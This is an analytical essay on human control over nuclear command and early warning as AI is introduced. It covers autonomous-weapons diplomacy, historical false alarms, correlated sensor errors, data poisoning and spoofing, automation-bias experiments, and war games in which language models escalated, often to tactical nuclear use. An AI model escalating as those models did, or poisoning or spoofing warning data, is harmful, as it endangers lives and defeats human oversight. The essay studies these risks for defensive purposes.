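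At the final session, from 31 August to 4 September, the chair proposed changing "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgement", so that "human" no longer described "control". States argued over the change at length. Israel supported it because the old order could suggest that a person must control the system continuously. It said that people can also exercise judgement through a system's design, its settings, mission planning and the decision to activate it. Britain argued that human mechanisms are only one part of the controls that the law may require. Greece preferred the old order but could accept the new one because the text made clear that humans exercise the control. Bangladesh feared that allowing humans to exercise control "directly or indirectly" would let their role become remote or procedural.

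The ICRC took a middle position. It told the meeting that the laws of war require people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon itself directly. Controlling the effects means being able to anticipate, direct and limit them. Under this reading, nobody may release a weapon whose effects they cannot foresee.

The group adopted its report by consensus on 4 September. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, the chair, Robert in den Bosch, told delegates the following week that the report requires control and human judgment to ensure compliance with the law applicable in armed conflict, and includes measures for exercising them. The report describes the weapons concerned as "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" without intervention by a human operating them, according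 to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The article warns that in a network of sensors and computers, this description could cover equipment that is not a weapon but might feed data to one. It is just as hard to define which equipment belongs to NC3.

Governments began to interpret the agreement differently before they had adopted it. According to the United Nations transcript of the last day, Türkiye said that "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. Russia said afterwards that human control is important but that each state should choose its forms and methods. Austria regretted that a few delegations had brought fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. These statements reflected a dispute over whether the measures are duties or options. Canada had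 argued that they are not cumulative obligations, while the ICRC had insisted that every one applies to every autonomous weapon, even if the details vary. That dispute matters more than the loss of the word "meaningful", because a government that can choose its own measures can claim that almost any adjective describes its control.

Eight of the nine nuclear-armed states, all but North Korea, are parties to the CCW, and none of them blocked the text. They would not support resolution 80/23, but they evidently tolerate a UN text on human control when it concerns conventional weapons, leaves the details open and comes from a forum where each of them has a veto.

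The review conference in November was supposed to decide what to do with the experts' work. Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, proposed opening negotiations on rules. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that when the conference ended on 21 November, countries had agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" a possible accord but had not committed to binding rules. Activists blamed Russia and the United States in particular. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a significant achievement but conceded that it could be viewed less favorably.

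The phrase "meaningful human control" is still used outside the diplomatic text. It appears in the title of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026), a statement published on 18 November, during the conference. Others had noticed its decline, and the programme that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, published for the September session includes a side event on "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'". The phrase still works well as a summary of what campaigners want. Governments have so far failed to agree on it, although the measures include parts of its content.

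### Does the idea carry over to nuclear weapons?

None of this legally applies to nuclear weapons, because the CCW covers only conventional ones, but some of the reasoning carries over. Switzerland complained that resolution 80/23 did not address what is specific to human control of nuclear weapons. It was right, and a definition would have to deal with at least three differences between nuclear and conventional weapons.

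The most obvious difference between nuclear and conventional weapons is that a single nuclear order can be decisive. Armed forces use air-defence guns and homing missiles often enough to learn from mistakes and tighten the limits. Nobody has that kind of record for nuclear launches. Setting limits in advance is a defensible way to control a ship's gun, but it becomes dangerous when activating the weapon means that a leader switches on a system that will retaliate by itself. Under Israel's account, in which people exercise judgment through design, settings and activation, that leader would have exercised judgment. The same would be true under a generous reading of control exercised "indirectly". The September formula would therefore be a poor model for a nuclear commitment unless it required a fresh human decision for each use.

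For the same reason, a human on the loop is not enough. If a launch goes ahead unless someone vetoes it, it will also go ahead when the telephone line is broken or the officer is dead. With a human in the loop, the launch needs someone's approval, so the same failures would prevent it. Those who rely on deterrence object that an enemy who can stop a retaliation by breaking the line may be tempted to try. The usual remedy is to add more lines and more people with authority to approve a launch, which does not require removing the human from the loop.

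The decision-maker also differs from the operator described in most of the definitions, who is trained on the system, works under a superior and can expect an investigation after a mistake. A president may have spent only a few hours in briefings on nuclear command and has no superior. The duty officers and engineers who understand the warning software have no authority to order or forbid a launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracing condition is satisfied if at least one person in the chain has the right understanding, so a well-informed engineer might satisfy it on behalf of a president who knows nothing about the program. That would be too lenient for nuclear command, because the engineer's doubts can affect the decision only if they reach the president in time.

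Accountability is also harder. Serving heads of state are immune from prosecution in other countries' courts, and of the nine nuclear-armed states, only France and Britain belong to the International Criminal Court. After a large nuclear war, there may be no functioning courts. Most accountability therefore has to come beforehand, from legislatures, inspectors and commanders who can ask who approved a piece of software and on what evidence, and from honest investigation of false alarms.

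The remaining difference is that governments dispute whether anyone can lawfully use nuclear weapons at all. In a 1996 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice found that their use would "generally be contrary" to the laws of war, but it could not decide whether this held in an extreme case of self-defence in which a state's survival was at stake. Both Horowitz and Scharre's definition and the September text treat control as a means of keeping the use of weapons lawful. The parties to the TPNW hold that no use of nuclear weapons is lawful, so for them control cannot serve that purpose. The nuclear-armed states hold that some uses can be lawful. The United States, for example, accepts that the laws of war govern its nuclear operations.

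The ICRC emphasizes control over a weapon's effects. If that means being able to anticipate and limit what the weapon does, then a person who orders a nuclear strike has to foresee the fires, the fallout and the enemy's reply. Planners may be able to estimate the blast from one small weapon on a remote military target reasonably well, as a defender of nuclear deterrence could point out, but nobody can estimate the reply with much confidence. By this standard, it is hard to say that a president could control a nuclear war, with or without AI.

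A narrower idea of control still applies to nuclear weapons. Whatever one thinks of these weapons, it is worse for a state to use them because of a program's mistake that no person was in a position to catch. Control in this sense concerns the decision and the evidence for it. A fully informed leader can still order something terrible, so this control does not make the use lawful or wise.

### Five conditions

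The conditions listed below are those that Article 36 and Roff and Moyes share, except legality, adapted to nuclear command. Different people can meet different conditions, provided they can reach one another before the decision. Each condition is a matter of degree, but meeting the others does not make up for a serious failure in one. Unlimited time, for example, does not help someone who has only a misleading summary.

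1. Information: the person deciding can see the evidence that matters, including evidence that there is no attack, and can find out what lies behind a summary. Someone has checked what the software discards.

2. Time: after the alarm reaches the person, enough time remains to question it. Exercises can measure this. The time that counts starts when the person learns of the alarm, which may be several minutes after a satellite has registered the heat.

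3. Real power to refuse: nothing is launched if the person says no, hesitates or cannot be reached. Officers who report doubts do not damage their careers by doing so, and people do refuse when an exercise includes a false alarm.

4. Understanding of the system: the officers who vouch for the software know how it fails and in what conditions. The leader does not need to know how the program works, but does need to know that it can be wrong and whom to ask.

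5. Accountability: records show who approved the software, who relied on it and what they saw, and someone outside the chain of command can examine them. An official who signs for a system without the information, time or power to refuse it has taken on the blame without gaining any control.

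## Human control over early warning

A president who learns of an attack from a single computer system has little control over the decision to respond. If the system reports an attack that is not happening, and nobody can check the report another way, the president will choose freely but on false information. The allies' pledge on "informing" decisions covers this problem in principle, but in practice leaders control such a decision only if the officers who advise them can see the evidence without relying on the same software.

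American officers could check warnings independently in 1979 and 1980, which helped them recognise false reports of hundreds of Soviet missiles. Machine learning could make warnings more accurate, but it could also remove that check, depending on where engineers install it.

### The two-sensor rule

Warning satellites detect heat, and sources other than a rocket motor can set off a false alarm. Radars detect radio waves reflected from solid objects, so sunlight on clouds doesn't affect them, but they can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. Radars can also give false alarms, as in 1960, when one picked up echoes from the Moon and reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012). A real attack should show up on both kinds of sensor, but few harmless events would.

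US senators Hart and Goldwater (1980) call this cross-check "dual phenomenology" in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* and describe it as a critical feature of the American system. Russia's system also combines satellites and radars. In *Reducing the Risk of an Accidental Launch*, Podvig (2006) calculated how long before the first impact each country would have confirmation from both. The United States would usually have it 20 to 25 minutes before, but Russia might have it only 15 to 17 minutes before, or even 10, because American submarines can fire from closer in and Russia's radars are nearer to the likely targets. Both countries have changed their sensors since then, but geography still favours the United States.

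Satellites sensitive enough to catch every launch also react to many harmless events. Hart and Goldwater counted 1,544 routine conferences among American duty officers in 1979, and 78 more about detections that might have threatened North America. In the first half of 1980, they counted 2,159 routine conferences and 69 about possible threats. The routine conferences, which dealt with harmless readings or changes to the equipment, averaged about seven a day. In those eighteen months, officers also called four "threat assessment conferences", which bring in more senior commanders, but no missile attack conference, which brings in the president.

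### The American false alarms of 1979 and 1980

One of the four conferences followed an error on 3 October 1979, when a radar mistook an old rocket body falling out of orbit for a missile fired from a submarine off Oregon. At four in the morning, the Pentagon telephoned Colonel William Odom, an aide to President Jimmy Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) records that Odom wondered how to use the "four or five minutes" that remained.

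On 9 November 1979, test data simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning computers. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, stresses that the screens showed a realistic all-out attack, unlike earlier false warnings. Ten fighters took off, and so did the plane from which a president would direct a nuclear war, without President Carter on board.

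Harold Brown, the defence secretary, described the false alarm in a memorandum to Carter, enclosed with *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, 1979). NORAD's display showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. Within a minute, officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which ran the bombers and land-based missiles, noticed that something was wrong. Readings from the satellites and radars also reached them directly, without passing through NORAD's computers. These sensors were working normally and had detected nothing. Officers dismissed the alarm in less than six minutes.

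Brown wanted to reassure the president, and other accounts are less reassuring than his. Brown told Carter that no nuclear forces had raised their alert level, but Kimball (2019) writes that American bomber and missile forces went on full alert. According to the headline of a later National Security Archive posting, NORAD concluded eight minutes after the alarm that an "Attack Was Underway".

In 1980 there were three more false alarms, on 28 May, 3 June and 6 June, which investigators blamed on a chip that cost 46 cents. NORAD tested its lines to the other command posts by constantly sending them a message in the format of a real warning, with zeros for the number of missiles. The chip changed some of the zeros to twos. On 3 June, according to the Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), SAC's display quickly went from 2 missiles to 200, and in less than two minutes SAC told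 its bomber crews to start their engines. But the sensors had detected nothing, NORAD's display was blank, and the Pentagon's display did not match SAC's. Officers realised within minutes that the data were false, though the alert lasted about half an hour.

Hart and Goldwater report that the Pentagon's duty officer called a threat assessment conference to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. But under standing procedures, the conference also put the Pacific Command's airborne command post on notice to take off, and it did. NORAD then changed a program to catch the error if it recurred. When it did, on 6 June, the program did not catch it in time, and SAC's crews started their engines again.

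In the best-known story from this period, Odom woke Brzezinski at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called again to say 2,200. Brzezinski believed that the president would have three to seven minutes to order retaliation. He was about a minute from calling Carter when Odom rang a third time to say that other warning systems showed no launches. The National Security Archive's 2012 account placed the calls in November 1979, but Kimball dates them to 3 June 1980. The June date seems more likely because that alarm began at 2:26 a.m.

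Hart and Goldwater rightly concluded that people had corrected a failure in the electronic part of the system. Officers could see that the display and the sensors disagreed, so they did not have to guess at Soviet intentions. The alarms are therefore evidence for the value of separate data paths as much as for human judgment. They do not show that the same officers would have caught the error if it had come from the sensors, or if all the data had passed through the faulty computer.

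The officers were also lucky in the timing. The political scientist Scott Sagan, cited by the National Security Archive, argues that a false alarm during a serious crisis or a Soviet missile test could have led to a more dangerous response. The Soviet Union could also react to what American forces did during a false alarm. Its leader, Leonid Brezhnev, wrote to Carter that the November alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger".

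NORAD built a separate site for testing software, changed the format of its line-check messages and added a display of what it was sending to others. SAC told its duty officers that, under most conditions, they should compare NORAD's report with the sensors before alerting the bomber crews. GAO, Congress's auditor, judged in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) that NORAD could have prevented the failures of November and June, but that no system could cover every exception. GAO testified a few years later, in *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, that false reports were continuing.

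### Petrov in 1983 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov commanded the bunker crew that had to judge such reports. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, think the false alarm occurred because the satellite, an American missile base and the sun had lined up so that high clouds reflected sunlight straight into the sensor. The designers had chosen the satellite's low viewing angle to keep out natural background light.

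This time the sensor itself was wrong, so Petrov could not find the error by looking at the raw data. Chatham House reports that he checked readings from other satellites in the system and that they agreed with the warning. If so, their agreement was weak evidence of an attack, because sensors of the same type can make the same mistake. The console gave the warning its highest reliability rating, which made him suspicious, and bad weather prevented a visual check. Radar had not confirmed the launches either, but Soviet radars could detect a missile only about 15 minutes before it arrived, and the flight took about 30 minutes. The lack of radar confirmation in the first half of the flight was therefore weak evidence of a false alarm.

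Petrov had perhaps eight to fifteen minutes for these checks. He later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50/50. He reported a false alarm, partly because he thought nobody would start a war with just five missiles.

Petrov's case is better evidence for human judgment than the American ones, because he used knowledge that the system did not have. He was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging its main computer, and he knew that the Soviet Union had rushed the system into service. But he was on duty only because a colleague was ill, and nobody knows what the colleague would have done. Petrov's argument that a real attack would involve more than five missiles would have led to the wrong conclusion in November 1979, when the false display showed a massive attack. It could also have failed in a real war if the attacker had opened with a few missiles aimed at the leadership. It is also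 not certain that Petrov was the only safeguard between the alarm and a launch. The system may have sent the warnings to the General Staff automatically, and the General Staff would then have had to consult the Soviet leader.

Forden and colleagues report that the Soviet Union apparently responded by adding a satellite the next year that watched the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not blind both views at once.

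On 25 January 1995, Russian radar detected a research rocket that Norwegian and American scientists had launched to study the northern lights. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear War and the Science Experiment of January 25, 1995*, the rocket looked like a Trident missile from an American submarine, on a path suited to a high-altitude explosion that would blind Russia's radars before a larger attack. Norway had given notice of the launch, but the notice had not reached the radar crews. Russian officers worked out within minutes that the rocket was no threat. It fell into the sea 24 minutes after launch, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a U.S. Missile*.

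President Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his "nuclear briefcase", the portable link to his commanders, for the first time. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) collects the conflicting accounts. A former CIA official called the incident the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, while Podvig rated the danger 3 out of 10. Podvig doubts that the alarm reached Yeltsin at all, and finds it plausible that officials staged the briefcase scene afterwards. His view is probably closer to the truth, because, as he understands it, the Russian system has no provision for launching in response to a single missile, and because the Kremlin had reason to remind the world of its arsenal.

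In 1995, unlike in 1983, the radar had detected a real rocket, but the crew had not received a message about the launch from another office. The case shows that a warning crew needs information from outside its own sensors. It shows very little about how a leader would judge a false warning of an attack, since it is unclear whether Yeltsin ever faced one.

### What machine learning could do

A program that compares heat sources with known launches could learn that a rocket plume brightens, moves and burns out in a recognisable way, while reflected sunlight changes with the positions of the sun and the satellite. Crews could then spend less time on clouds and fires. Saltini adds in her 2025 brief that AI might also distinguish between types of attack and find signs of launch preparations in satellite images.

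Machine learning could also merge the data. The satellite and the radar could each have their own program, with an officer comparing the two assessments, or engineers could feed both sets of readings into one program that gives a single assessment. The single program can be more accurate, because two faint signals may be convincing together when neither is convincing alone. But with it the officer can no longer see whether the sensors' readings conflict, and American crews recognised the false alarms of 1979 and 1980 by noticing such conflicts.

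A less obvious link could do similar damage. If a satellite detection makes the radar's program search one patch of sky more intensively and accept weaker echoes there, the radar becomes more likely to confirm the satellite's report, whether or not it is correct. Shanahan warns more generally that an error in one AI model could spread through linked systems.

### How a shared error weakens the second sensor

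Even an accurate warning satellite can give more false alarms than real ones, because attacks are so rare. Suppose, using invented figures, that the chance of a real attack on any given day is 1 in 100,000, and that a satellite detects 99% of attacks but also gives a false alarm on 1 day in 10,000. Over 10 million such days, there would be 100 attacks, of which the satellite would detect 99, and about 1,000 false alarms. An alarm would therefore have about a 9% chance (99 in 1,099) of being real.

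Suppose a radar is added that also detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If its errors are independent of the satellite's, it will confirm 98 of the 99 real attacks but only about 1 of the 1,000 false alarms. An alarm from both sensors then means about a 99% chance of attack, even though the radar gives false alarms ten times as often as the satellite.

Suppose instead that both sensors pass their readings through a shared layer of AI, and that this makes the radar repeat half of the satellite's false alarms. The radar will still confirm 98 real attacks, but it will also confirm about 500 false alarms. The chance that a confirmed alarm is real falls to 98 in 598, or about 16%. The table adds two milder cases.

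| Invented example, over 10 million days | Real attacks reported | False attacks reported | Chance that the report is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite alone | 99 | 1,000 | 9% |
| Both sensors, independent errors | 98 | 1 | 99% |
| Both, radar repeats 1 in 100 of the satellite's false alarms | 98 | 11 | 90% |
| Both, radar repeats 1 in 10 | 98 | 101 | 49% |
| Both, radar repeats half | 98 | 500 | 16% |

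A second sensor is valuable mainly because it makes different mistakes from the first. Testing each sensor separately would not show whether the two make mistakes at the same time, because even in the worst case the radar would still give a false alarm on only about 1 day in 1,000. Engineers would have to test the two together and look at what the radar does on days when the satellite is wrong.

The example also shows why a second sensor that detects nothing is strong evidence against an attack. If the satellite gives an alarm, but an independent radar has had time to detect any missiles and has found none, the chance of a real attack is only about 1 in 1,000.

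All these results depend on how likely an attack was before the alarm. If a crisis raised the daily chance of attack to 1 in 1,000, an alarm from the satellite alone would mean a 91% chance of attack. Leaders can reasonably take an alarm more seriously in a crisis, but if they overestimate the danger, they will also put too much faith in a false alarm. No computer can measure that initial chance of attack from sensor readings.

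### Scarce data and corrupted data

Engineers have plenty of recordings of test missiles, space rockets and the things that cause false alarms, but none of a large nuclear missile attack, because there has never been one. A program can therefore learn from real data to tell a rocket from a cloud, but not to tell an attack from a test, a research flight or a single missile fired by mistake.

Engineers have to use simulations for the attack itself. The Future of Life Institute's *Risks of Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)* (2023) points out that AI systems have often failed in use even after training on real data, which makes simulated data a greater worry. A simulation reflects its designers' beliefs about how an enemy would attack. If they assume that an attack always involves hundreds of missiles, the program may learn Petrov's argument as a fixed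 rule, whereas Petrov was able to doubt it. More capable AI does not solve this, because there are still no real attacks to train it on.

Testing has the same problem. Engineers would need about 30,000 days, or 82 years, without a false alarm to be 95% confident that a sensor gives one on no more than 1 day in 10,000. They can shorten this by replaying old recordings if the recordings cover enough different conditions. They would need about 300 attacks without a miss to be equally confident that the sensor detects at least 99% of attacks, and they would have to simulate all of these attacks or piece them together from test launches.

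An opponent can also corrupt the data. Spoofing means giving a sensor or program false input, so that it reports something that isn't there or misses something real. Data poisoning means tampering with the examples a program learns from, so that it later makes a particular mistake. Poisoning can be harder to discover, because the program may work normally until it encounters the conditions the opponent chose. The Federation of American Scientists' workshop considered the risk of poisoning still high in 2025.

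An enemy would rarely want to fake a nuclear attack on a country whose missiles it fears, though a third party might. An enemy would more plausibly try to hide a real attack or make crews distrust their equipment. Two independent sensors help against all of these because the opponent has to deceive both in ways that match. If both sensors rely on the same program, the opponent has a single target, and even two programs that look separate can learn the same mistake from shared training examples.

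The Future of Life Institute lists two relevant safeguards. Governments could rule out any launch decision based on a single source of information, and researchers could develop backup programs that do the same task but learn from different data. The backup would help less if both sets of data came from simulations with the same assumptions. Simulated data also needs to be kept out of the live warning system. It caused the November 1979 false alarm, and a simulation realistic enough to train a modern program would also be realistic enough to alarm a crew.

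### The case for AI in warning

Existing arrangements are not safe enough for governments to dismiss a better tool. The bomber crews started their engines twice in four days because a cheap chip failed, and in 1983 a great deal may have depended on who was on the night shift. People get tired and frightened, and they interpret the same evidence differently. A program applies the same standard at any hour. It can also examine far more readings than a crew could, which matters more as armed forces add satellites.

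Software could probably have helped in most of the historical cases. A program with data on the sun's position could have flagged the 1983 alarm as a likely reflection, and the Russians later modified their hardware and software to filter out such events. A program that compared NORAD's outgoing messages with its incoming data would have caught the errors of June 1980 almost at once. NORAD later added checks of this kind, which did not need machine learning. In 1995 a program could have matched the Norwegian rocket to its launch notice, if someone had entered the notice.

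Fewer false alarms would have several benefits. In the invented example, if AI cut the satellite's false alarms to a tenth without missing more attacks, an alarm from the satellite alone would mean a 50% chance of attack instead of 9%. Crews would also be less likely to become careless. In 1980, Brown was determined that repeated false alarms should not cause people to ignore a real one. Faster classification could give a leader an extra minute or two, which would help most in a country like Russia that has less time to decide. A government that is confident it is not under attack also has less reason to fire first in a crisis. Shanahan, who is generally wary of AI in nuclear command, lists better early warning among AI's possible stabilising effects.

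Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' workshop thought AI was most useful where real data exist, success is easy to measure and people can check the results. Distinguishing rockets from reflections meets these conditions fairly well, but judging whether an attack is under way, with only minutes to decide, does not.

Podvig raises a more fundamental objection, that a better warning system can increase the danger. Officers who know their equipment is unreliable will question an alarm, while those who trust it may not. A trusted system might therefore produce fewer false alarms but make it more likely that one of them leads to a launch. In 2006 he thought the United States already faced this risk, and that repairing Russia's decaying system could create it there.

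The objection is sound in principle. If false alarms become ten times rarer but officers become twenty times more likely to believe each one, the overall risk doubles. But nobody has measured how much trust would rise, and deliberately keeping a poor system so that officers stay sceptical is hard to justify, partly because it leaves them more likely to dismiss a real attack. Podvig proposes to stop relying on warning for launch decisions and to keep missiles off high alert, which would make false alarms less dangerous whatever the quality of the software. Odom made a related argument in 1979, when he opposed plans to launch missiles on electronic warning because the sensors were "just not good enough", according to the National Security Archive (2019).

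As long as governments keep the option of launching on warning, the safest way to add AI is to improve each sensor separately. If the satellite's false alarms were cut to a tenth but the radar repeated half of those that remained, a confirmed alarm would have only about a 66% chance of being true, compared with 99% for the older, independent pair. Separate programs with separate training data would keep most of the benefit. Officers would also need direct access to each sensor's readings and a display that shows when the two disagree.

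## Human control over the decision to launch

A common argument holds that AI cannot start a nuclear war as long as a person must approve every launch. The approval rule does guarantee something narrower, which is that no program can fire a nuclear weapon by itself. But a program could still mislead the person who approves. To reach its conclusion, the argument needs four premises:

1. The person has enough time to judge whether a launch is justified.
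2. The person has information that did not come from the system behind the recommendation.
3. The person is able and willing to refuse.
4. No launch order can go out without the person's approval.

When a launch requires the president's approval, a wrong recommendation to launch is dangerous only if the president accepts it. If the president would accept one wrong recommendation in ten, the requirement removes 90% of the danger. Time, independent information and willingness to refuse all make the president less likely to accept a wrong recommendation, but none of them helps if an order can go out without anyone asking the president.

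### Time to judge

Leaders have the least time to decide under launch on warning, the option of firing before the enemy's missiles arrive. A president who wants to keep that option has only minutes, and Shanahan fears this may not be enough time to examine AI's part in the intelligence behind the recommendations. Waiting for the first explosions would give a president longer, provided that enough weapons and communication links would survive them. The time available therefore depends more on strategy, geography and the kinds of weapons on each side than on software.

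Faster warning software could save a minute or two, but armed forces often use faster processing to make more decisions rather than to think longer about each one. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how US Central Command reportedly used Maven, a targeting system, in the war against Iran. Information that used to take hours or days to reach senior commanders reached them in minutes, which helped the United States attack thousands of targets in a short time. The comparison with nuclear command is loose, because a president does not have to approve thousands of separate nuclear strikes. Still, officers used to deciding in minutes may see a president's request for ten more minutes as a dangerous delay.

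### Information from somewhere else

Separate sensors can protect a president from a false warning, but a launch decision also depends on judgments that no sensor can make, such as what the enemy intends and how it would respond. If one language model summarises the intelligence, predicts the enemy's reply and ranks the options, its mistakes will be consistent across all three tasks. Asking a second adviser will not help much if that adviser's staff used the same model. If AI-assisted work reaches leaders unlabelled, as Shanahan fears, they will have no reason to look for another source.

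The Soviet Union had a version of this problem long before language models. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) describes VRYAN, a Soviet computer program that assessed the risk of an American nuclear first strike. The Soviets fed it selective data that tended to confirm their existing beliefs about American aggressiveness, which biased its results. According to a 1990 review by a US presidential intelligence board, this bias contributed to a scare in 1983, when the Soviet Union raised the readiness of its nuclear forces in response to the NATO exercise Able Archer.

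Historians disagree about how close that scare came to war. But people controlled the Soviet weapons throughout, and the program only made calculations. Its output could look like independent evidence when it was largely the Soviets' own suspicions expressed as numbers. A language model could mislead a government in the same way if officials gave it mainly reports that already assumed the worst.

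The premise about information can hold if at least one adviser works from sources that the program did not select or summarise, and the president knows which adviser that is. Otherwise the president may hear five advisers agree without learning that they all relied on the same summary.

### Would the person refuse?

Automation bias is the usual reason to doubt that people would refuse to launch. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested for it in 9,000 adults from nine countries, including all five nuclear-weapon States. The samples in China and Russia included only urban adults.

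The participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own armed forces or to an enemy. They learned three identifying features and did five practice rounds, then ten real rounds with seven or ten seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, after answering, they received advice that the survey attributed to either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and they could change their answer. The survey described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still in testing. The advice was right or wrong at random.

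People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. The advice often agreed with their first answer, so they must have changed their answer more often than that when it disagreed. For AI advice, the predicted rate of changing was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a little more, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how well they understand it.

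People who had got every practice round wrong changed their answers more than 25% of the time after AI advice, compared with 18% for those who had got every round right. The AI was the most persuasive of the untested advisers, so people seem to have trusted an untested program more than an untested analyst. They did not simply prefer machines, though, because the human analyst was the most persuasive of the well-tested advisers.

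These figures measure how much people relied on advice, not how often it misled them. Some participants may have been right to change their answers, because good advice can correct a wrong one. The participants also had nothing at stake, and they were members of the public, not officers. Horowitz and Kahn cite research showing that people become more cautious about algorithms as the stakes rise, which suggests that a president might resist such advice more than these participants did.

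Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the original sample who were of similar age and had also been to university. The cadets changed their answers in 14% of the rounds with advice and the public in 23%. A second set of figures in the paper is lower, at 6.5% and 11.6%, but the cadets' rate is still little more than half the public's.

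The cadets also paid more attention to how well the adviser had been tested. By the second set of figures, they changed their answers 8.5% of the time when it was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, while the public's rate hardly differed. The cadets were also more sceptical of AI in general. More of them disagreed than agreed that AI is more accurate than humans, while the public clearly tended to agree. Kahn and colleagues conclude that military education may help officers to trust AI about as much as it deserves.

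That conclusion is plausible, but the cadets were also much better at the task. They got 77% of the practice rounds right, while the public got 52%, hardly better than guessing. People who are good at a task have less reason to take advice, and the original experiment found that they do take less. Some of the difference between the groups' results may therefore come from skill at recognising aircraft rather than a better understanding of AI. The public had also answered in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot.

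Neither experiment included a nuclear decision, and the choices of 22-year-old cadets are weak evidence of how a president would decide. The cadets are more like the duty officers who would assess a warning, and the results are mildly reassuring about how those officers would perform. But a review of earlier research, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more errors of this kind with a program that is almost always right than with one whose accuracy varies. That supports Podvig's worry about trusted warning systems, because nuclear warning software would have to be almost always right before anyone would install it.

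Accidents have happened both when people relied too much on automation and when they wrongly rejected it. In 2003, Patriot air-defence batteries were involved in two accidents that killed three people. Horowitz and Kahn blame them partly on faulty automatic identification and partly on an established practice of defaulting to the automated settings. In 1988, according to Kahn and colleagues, the computer system on the American cruiser *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification and shot the airliner down. All 290 people on board died. A crew taught never to trust the computer would have done no better, so training has to teach people when to overrule the computer as well as that they are allowed to.

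Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' workshop warned that people who rely on a program for years may gradually lose the skill to do its work themselves. An officer in that position might feel that something was wrong but have no grounds for saying so. Experts there also said that people sometimes follow a machine's instructions even when they can see obvious reasons not to.

### What language models advise

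If people tend to accept a program's advice, it matters what the program advises. Researchers have studied this by having language models play war games. Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) note in *Human vs. Machine* that when the US military tried replacing human players with earlier computer models, play became more "rational" but included more nuclear use.

In 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues published an early test in which language models made decisions for invented countries. According to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), most of the models escalated, some began arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The escalation was sudden and followed no reliable pattern. The study is now mainly of historical interest because newer models have replaced all those it tested.

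Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a game about a crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The experts played in 48 teams, and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o each simulated a whole team. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, compared with 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. The more advanced models resembled the experts less, but they didn't necessarily play worse, because the game had no correct answers.

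All three models chose to hold fire unless fired upon more often than the experts did, but the two newer ones also chose more often to let an AI weapon select targets. The models' choices hardly changed when the simulated team members were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths", and their simulated debates were implausibly polite. Oddly, telling the players to protect American lives and their ships and to avoid escalation made GPT-3.5 more likely to open fire on Chinese vessels. The game offered no nuclear options and these models are also out of date, but the experiment is still valuable because so few others compare models with humans.

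In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash act as the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely modelled on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. Each turn, both leaders assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced what they intended to do, and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

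In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for military targets in a limited area. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice without choosing it, because the game simulated accidents by occasionally replacing a player's action with a more extreme one. No model ever chose any of the eight possible concessions, even when it was losing badly.

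GPT-5.2's play differed most between games with and without a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17% of the time and lost every game. With one, it used them in every game and won 75%. Payne cautions that the deadlines came with different stories, so he could not separate the two effects. If the deadline was the cause, a staff that had found the model restrained in tests without a deadline could get very different advice from it during a crisis, when the president has minutes to decide.

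However, the rules encouraged escalation. After each turn, the side that had chosen the more extreme action gained territory, and a large enough lead won the game, so conceding was nearly always a losing move. In some briefings, the aggressor was also told that the opportunity might not come again. Payne replies to the charge that his set-up steered the models by pointing out how differently they behaved in the same scenarios. Those differences are good evidence that the set-up doesn't explain everything, but the rules could still have raised the level of violence for all three models.

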